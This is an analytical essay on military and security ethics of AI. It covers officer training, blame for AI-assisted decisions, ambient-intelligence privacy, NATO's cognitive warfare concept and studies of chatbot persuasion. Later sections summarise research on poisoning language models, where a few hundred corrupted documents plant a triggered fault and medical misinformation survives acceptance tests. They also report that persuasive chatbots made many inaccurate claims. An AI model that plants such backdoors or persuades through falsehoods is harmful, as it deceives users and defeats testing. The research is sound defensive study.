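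### Masakowski's answer is to train leaders

Masakowski approaches the problem by focusing on officers. In the dedication of the AI volume, she quotes a proverb that anyone who wants a hundred years of prosperity should "grow leaders". She had already written a book chapter called "Leaders and Ethical Leadership", and from 2017 she co-chaired a NATO research group on leadership with Brigadier General Matthew Petersen of Britain's Defence Academy. NATO (2022) published the group's report as *Leader Development for NATO Multinational Military Operations*.

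The group considered the operations NATO might face by 2035. In the executive summary, NATO sorts the abilities leaders will need into six domains: cognitive, social, personal, professional, technological and transformational. Ethics is not one of them, but the group examined how to develop ethical leaders as a separate theme, alongside the use of technology. It recommended combining education, training and experience from exercises. Contributors came from ten countries, so the framework is not Masakowski's alone.

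Some of this would help on the destroyer, because an officer who has seen the software fail in an exercise is more likely to know when to doubt it. It is much less certain that training makes people behave more ethically. The trade publisher Halldale, in its notice *NATO Award for Report on "Leader Development for NATO Multinational Military Operations"* (2022), observes that some of the qualities the report calls for are more a matter of attitude than of training. Another NATO study found that leaders with high ethical competence tend to have a strong moral compass and to be good at spotting ethical dilemmas. But one of the researchers says in the Swedish Defence University's *What characteristics lead to high ethical competence?* (2024) that few studies examine what makes a leader behave ethically.

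NATO planned a follow-up workshop to "test and validate" the leadership framework against current thinking among its own specialists. A better test would compare the decisions of officers who had received the training with those of officers who hadn't.

Casebeer told MINDWORKS that when he taught at the Air Force Academy, cadets who cheated in exams had often planned badly and gone several nights without sleep. He concluded that they needed to learn to plan their time, and that lecturing them about honesty at the moment of temptation was not necessarily the way to help. The same probably applies to a watch officer, for whom a longer warning time or a better display might prevent more wrongful deaths than another ethics seminar. Masakowski's background in human factors should make her sympathetic to this view.

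Training also leaves the students' questions unanswered. Even a well-trained officer needs to know what standard a court will judge her by, and good training may raise that standard, since she can't plead ignorance of a fault her instructors showed her. Policymakers could help by stating that an AI recommendation is never an order, and that a court will judge an officer by what she could reasonably have known at the time.

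### Can people share responsibility with software?

In 2023 Masakowski wrote that people will share responsibility with AI systems, although humans must still make the decision to use them. Whether this fits the instrument view depends on what she means by responsibility. If she means having a task, as when a radar is responsible for tracking aircraft, then people already share responsibility with machines, and Shanks Kaurin and Hart would have no reason to object.

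But the word can also mean blame, and then the two positions conflict. If software is only an instrument, it can't carry a share of the blame for the fishermen, and pretending that it could would do harm. Suppose a court decided that the officer was 60% to blame and the software 40%. Nobody could answer for the 40%, and the captain and the supplier would have reason to make the software's share as large as possible. It therefore makes more sense to read Masakowski as talking about tasks, which also fits her insistence that people decide whether to use AI.

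That insistence offers less protection than it seems to. Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, warn that once commanders have deployed autonomous weapons, people will not be able to change or cancel the targets. The decision to use the weapons may then be the last one a person makes. If so, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever made it, perhaps an admiral who approved the system months earlier, and a court martial of the officer on watch would try the wrong person.

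### What the officer may feel afterwards

Even if a court clears the officer, she may still believe that she killed the fishermen. Jonathan Alexander, a Navy chaplain and former infantry officer, writes about this kind of moral injury in *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025). Moral injury is damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their values. Alexander argues that a person who works closely with an autonomous weapon may become morally "enmeshed" with it and feel responsible for what it does, whereas some writers expect such weapons to reduce moral injury because machines would do the killing.

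Alexander begins with the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool form a "collective" that acts together. Latour's example was a chimpanzee knocking down a banana with a stick. Alexander compares this with a Marine and a rifle, and with a commander who carries the moral weight of what individual Marines do out of sight. The comparison with the commander is less convincing, because those Marines are moral agents who can share the blame. Alexander grants that Latour's idea doesn't settle the matter.

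Later in the article in the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, he gives other evidence that is closer to military life. Bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, held funeral-like rituals to mourn some that were destroyed, and on rare occasions risked their lives to protect one. This shows that soldiers can become attached to machines, but not that they would feel guilty about a machine's killings, since these robots were there to deal with bombs.

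Alexander makes a stronger argument with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people shouldn't blame the driver, but they would think something was wrong with him if he felt no regret. The officer who followed a reasonable recommendation and killed six fishermen is in much the same position. Alexander's argument is compatible with the instrument view, because the officer's regret doesn't make her guilty or make the software an agent.

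No one knows how often this would happen. Alexander relies on studies of drone crews, which conflict. One found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft in rates of mental health diagnoses, while a review reported more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. In any case, drone crews themselves decide whether to fire. Alexander suggests that losing that decision could be distressing in its own way, and he calls for research on the people who will operate autonomous weapons. He also wants chaplains and mental health specialists to help shape policy on those weapons, and he wants officers and enlisted personnel to get more ethics training. Masakowski would agree about the training, but Alexander also wants it to prepare people for the regret they may feel even when they have done nothing wrong.

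## How could AI be turned against people's judgement and privacy?

Unlike officers on a destroyer, who get at least some training in when to doubt their software, civilians use AI many times a day without any. This worries Masakowski in her opening chapter. People type questions into Google, she writes, and "implicitly trust" that the answers are reliable. She thinks this habit has prepared them to let the same systems shape their politics.

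Masakowski cites Russia's interference in the 2016 American presidential election as evidence that AI helps adversaries influence a nation's politics. It is a weak example. Paid staff in St Petersburg wrote the posts, although the platforms' software helped decide who saw them. Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, compared the Russian posts that nearly 1,500 Americans could have seen with their survey answers. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures. The study doesn't cover other platforms or the emails that Russian officers stole and leaked, so the interference may have mattered in another way.

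Her point about trust has held up better, because a chatbot gives people one fluent answer, whereas a search engine in 2020 mostly gave them a list of pages to compare.

### Could an enemy take over a smart city?

Masakowski also writes that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, can be used to monitor people's thoughts, social interactions and political views. "Thoughts" goes too far, since the device records speech, but what people say at home reveals a good deal. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges over how long it had kept children's recordings.

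Digital cities link traffic, energy and public services through shared networks of sensors. She makes the bolder claim that an enemy could "readily" convert the design of such a city into a command and control grid for war. Part of this has happened. In January 2024 Ukraine's security service said that Russia had hacked two surveillance cameras in Kyiv and used them to observe air defences during a missile attack.

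Running a war through a city's network requires much more than spying through a camera. The attacker would need lasting access to water, electricity and traffic systems built by different suppliers, and would have to stop the city's engineers from switching the systems off. This is easier if the city puts everything on one platform, but it is still difficult.

Masakowski's remedy is to design AI systems in line with the values of the society that uses them. This offers little protection where the government values surveillance, as in the Chinese programmes she describes. Keeping the traffic system separate from the water system and deleting unneeded footage would protect people more.

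### Homes that anticipate their owners

Masakowski had raised many of these concerns four years earlier in a *Northern Plains Ethics Journal* article (2016), written with Jason Smythe, a police crime analyst, and Thomas Creely, an ethicist at the War College. The article is about **ambient intelligence**, which is computing built into a person's surroundings that senses what is going on and responds without a command. Such a system identifies who is present, compares their behaviour with a stored profile, infers what they want and acts on the inference.

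The three authors saw benefits in homes that monitored health and diet, which could help to care for the more than 200 million people over sixty in China. Georgia Tech had built an experimental "Aware Home" for similar uses. Suppose such a home detects that an elderly man hasn't opened his refrigerator since yesterday and alerts his daughter. The alert may save his life, but a burglar with access to the same record would learn when he sleeps, and an insurer would learn how much he drinks.

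*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* expects the same technology to defend networks. The "digital Butler" that anticipates its owner's wishes might become a security guard that anticipates an intruder's plans. But the book warns that a system could misread a person's intentions, with dire consequences. When an intention is rare, most alarms about it would be false, as with the hostile vessels near the port.

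The main ethical argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* is that someone who lets a machine choose for them has surrendered their independence, privacy and freedom. This is too broad. A woman who lets a thermostat set the temperature is still free, because she knows what it does and can turn it off. The book accepts that people may delegate routine tasks. The argument is stronger for choices that people don't know a machine is making, such as which news story a smart speaker reads out first.

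They compare the ambient home to the Panopticon, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching and so had to behave as if one always was. The comparison is imperfect because the prisoners knew about the guard, while a family may forget about the sensors within a week, and will then behave naturally and reveal more.

Mark Hagerott, a former naval engineer who was then chancellor of the North Dakota University System, reviewed the article in the same Northern Plains Ethics Institute journal. He urged governments to set rules early, because habits and investments "lock in" a technology and make it hard to change. He also asked who would notice if hackers took over the software that detects hackers. In the Stuxnet attack, malicious code damaged Iranian equipment, and neither the operators nor their security software detected it.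 Hagerott suggested that laws might limit the speed and sophistication of such combined systems. Such limits would be hard to enforce. His question about detection still applies to Masakowski's hope that AI will protect the networks it runs on.

### The digital surrogate

James Peltz and Anita Street, who both worked for the US government, wrote the chapter on privacy in Masakowski's volume. In their summary, they blame a business model in which companies profit from collecting data and people accept confusing terms in exchange for convenience and "free" services. Third parties, including governments, then get access to the data in many ways. Someone could use these records to build a "digital surrogate", a copy of a person that might one day share that person's thoughts, buying habits and pattern of life with whoever owns the data. Peltz and Street ask what might remind people to value privacy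 and whether the surrogate itself will need protection, but the summary doesn't give their answers.

The surrogate has since become much less speculative. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The model matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. But these participants had agreed to a long interview, and a surrogate built from shopping records might be much cruder.

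Reminding people to value privacy probably won't be enough to protect it. Someone who reads every privacy agreement still has to accept it or go without the service, and a friend's phone can still record them. Limits on what companies may collect would protect people who never read the terms.

### What NATO means by cognitive warfare

By 2022 Masakowski's concern had moved from privacy to hostile manipulation. On 23 February, the day before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she spoke to the Naval War College Foundation about how psychological warfare could shape the way people think and act, according to a notice posted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

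In March 2023 NATO's Science and Technology Organization published *Mitigating and Responding to Cognitive Warfare*, which Masakowski edited with Janet Blatny. It came from a specialist team that included seven allied nations. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a later report from the alliance's chief scientist, repeats the team's description of the goal of cognitive warfare as "exploiting facets of cognition to disrupt, undermine ...". The targets include civilians as well as soldiers. The corresponding defence, **cognitive security**, protects people's judgement, and the information and AI systems it relies on, from manipulation.

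Propaganda promotes a view, and NATO treats it as one tactic among several. Psychological operations are planned military activities that use communication to influence approved audiences for specific objectives. Dropping leaflets that urge one regiment to surrender is a psychological operation. Cognitive warfare is broader because it can use any means, need not have a particular audience, and often aims to create chaos without crossing the threshold of armed conflict. For example, a state might spread five contradictory stories about who bombed a bridge so that people stop trusting any account.

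The specialist team organised the knowledge needed for defence into a diagram called the House Model. Its pillars are three sciences, and four other areas run across them. The house rests on NATO's legal and ethical frameworks.

The model is meant for cases like Russia's conduct before the invasion. NATO's chief scientist cites Russia's conflicting narratives and false flags, which are staged acts blamed on an opponent. On 18 February 2022, separatist leaders in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine released videos announcing an urgent evacuation, claiming that Ukraine was about to attack. Data in the files showed that they had recorded the videos two days earlier. The model would divide an investigation roughly as follows.

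| Part of the House Model | A question about the videos |
| --- | --- |
| Cognitive neuroscience | How does fear affect a viewer's reasoning? |
| Cognitive and behavioural science | Why would a viewer believe the announcement? |
| Social and cultural science | What had eight years of conflict led people in Donbas to expect from Kyiv? |
| Situational awareness and sensemaking | Could foreign governments tell an evacuation from a pretext for war? |
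| Cognitive effects | Did the makers want to frighten people, distract them or justify an invasion? |
| Modus operandi (the adversary's methods) | Did they time the videos to fit troop movements and other false claims? |
| Technology enablers | How did the videos spread, and what did the files reveal? |

NATO also connects the model to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Russia could not stop its opponents from observing its troops on Ukraine's border, because satellites photographed them. It had a better chance of confusing them at the second step, when they had to work out whether the troops meant an exercise, a bluff or an invasion. A government that misread the troops' purpose might then delay its decisions.

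Some governments misjudged what Russia would do. France's senior military officer later said that French analysts had expected Russia to choose another option because conquering Ukraine would cost too much. But that was a reasonable inference from Russia's interests, and they could have made it without seeing any Russian disinformation. The House Model helps investigators list what to look into, but it doesn't let them measure how much the manipulation contributed to the mistake.

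### Is the concept too loose?

Academic critics object that cognitive warfare is loosely defined and fits poorly with academic research. Deppe and Schaal (2024), in a political science article also called *Cognitive Warfare*, observe that the mix of disciplines in NATO's concept has hindered a single definition. A psychologist can test whether a fake video changes what people believe about a general, but a concept that combines the video with a cyberattack, brain science and public distrust of institutions is much harder to test.

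NATO doesn't answer these critics by name, but its chief scientist's report accepts that definitions vary in the literature, lists how cognitive warfare differs from older operations, and argues that the independent sciences in the House Model become interdependent in practice. The report's named contributor is Blatny, who edited the 2023 report with Masakowski, so this is a restatement by one of the concept's developers.

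The reply only partly succeeds. Combining several sciences is sensible if an attack combines several methods. But the 2023 wording is broad enough to cover an honest health campaign or a novelist, since both try to influence decisions. NATO adds that an attacker need not know what change in behaviour will result. This may describe some real campaigns, but it makes success almost impossible to measure, since nearly any outcome could count. A newer definition, the fight for "Cognitive Superiority", adds little because that term is also undefined.

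A 2025 article in *The Three Swords*, the magazine of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, offers a better definition of cognitive attacks, as orchestrated information activities "designed with hostile intent" to manipulate what people believe and do. This definition excludes the health campaign, although investigators still have to prove hostile intent. The article also argues that a purely military view is insufficient, which is right because most of the targets are civilians and most of the relevant evidence comes from civilian research.

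### How far can a chatbot change political views?

In a chapter of the 2023 report, Masakowski and her co-author Sivertsen describe several ways to use AI in an attack. Software can produce persuasive content automatically. Deepfakes, realistic fabricated images, video or sound, can show people doing things they never did. Facial recognition can identify individuals for tracking or intimidation. Data poisoning corrupts the data an AI system learns from, so that the system later behaves wrongly.

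Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) have since measured the first of these in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group, and about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. More generally, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

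Views about candidates are harder to change, at least in the United States. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

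These are large effects for a single conversation. But a four-point shift on a scale doesn't mean that 4% of voters changed sides, and the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot. A hostile government would first have to get people to start a political conversation and stay in it.

The experiments also bear on the digital surrogate. If manipulation depends on knowing someone intimately, privacy is a strong defence against it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual added much less than training a model to persuade and having it offer plenty of information. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reported a different result. Its 900 participants debated either a person or the language model GPT-4. When the model had basic personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates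 that were not tied. Without those facts it had no clear advantage.

The British study is far larger and covers many more models, so it deserves more weight. But neither study tested the case that Masakowski, Peltz and Street fear, in which a model has years of recordings from someone's kitchen. For now, there are better reasons to protect privacy than tailored propaganda, such as blackmail.

### How little bad data does it take?

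Hagerott cites an early example of the harm bad data can cause. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot that learned from the people it talked to, and in less than a day it was repeating neo-Nazi language. Developers now have more control over training, but they collect text from so many sources that nobody can read it all.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a fault in models of every size they tested. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest model learned from more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect of the corrupted documents, which made up about 0.00016%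 of its training text.

The fault made the models produce nonsense under a particular condition. Causing that is much simpler than making a military system misidentify one country's ships, and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Even so, the result undercuts the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data.

A medical study comes closer to the harm that Masakowski and Sivertsen have in mind. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to give harmful answers, yet it did as well as a clean model on standard medical tests. A navy could therefore buy a poisoned system that passes its acceptance tests. Buyers would have to test for the errors an enemy would want, which is hard when they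 can't list them all.

### Have the defences been tested?

The defences in the chapter with Sivertsen are certified data sources, criteria for trustworthy AI, tools that detect manipulation, and critical thinking taught from childhood. Researchers have tested some of these, mostly outside military settings.

Certification shows where data came from, but a respected source can still contain a corrupted page. Alber and colleagues also checked a model's medical statements against a structured database of established knowledge, which caught about 92% of the harmful content. This worked because medicine has such databases, but there is no equivalent for determining whether a convoy is carrying weapons or a ceasefire offer is sincere.

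Criteria for trustworthy AI are harder to test because words like "reliable" and "transparent" must first be turned into measurable requirements that a supplier could fail. Almost any supplier can claim to be trustworthy, but a navy could require, for instance, that a ship-recognition system keep its error rate below 2% after testers secretly alter some of its training data.

Deepfake detectors do badly on fakes from the real world. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built their test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, from deepfakes that had circulated on social media and elsewhere in 2024. On a standard measure of performance, openly available detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for sound and 45% lower for images than they had on older tests. Commercial tools did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Detectors are therefore useful for choosing what an analyst should examine, but passing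 one shouldn't count as proof that a recording is real.

There is stronger evidence for teaching children. In a randomised trial of more than 10,000 primary school children in Uganda, published in *The Lancet* in 2017, Nsangi and colleagues tested lessons on judging claims about medical treatments. Afterwards, 69% of the children who had received the lessons passed a test of these skills, compared with 27% of those who hadn't. This supports Masakowski's view that schools can teach critical thinking early. But the children taking the test knew they had to assess a claim, which is easier than noticing that a claim needs assessing when they come across it on a phone.

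As of April 2025, NATO counted twenty research activities on cognitive warfare, involving more than 200 experts. Eleven were complete. The chief scientist's report gives no measured result for any defence, and only six of the activities are open to public release. Some of the others may include good trials, but outsiders can't check. The report describes the studies as purely defensive, but its foreword calls for investment in the ability to "defend against and conduct" cognitive warfare.

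Human defenders may also be too slow. In *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare*, van Diggelen, Rowa and colleagues (2025) warn that AI could make foreign information operations numerous enough to overwhelm human defenders, and they propose using AI to respond at the necessary scale and speed. Kosack and Krüger, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, a paper for the same NATO series, note that adding AI brings its own risks, which have led to calls for meaningful human control. That control conflicts with speed and scale if a person has to approve every reply to ten thousand false posts. A person could instead approve the facts and the rules for using them, then check a sample of the replies.

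In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The participants knew they were talking to an AI. If a defence ministry secretly did the same to its own citizens, it would be using technology to change their decisions without their knowledge, even if everything the chatbot told them was true.
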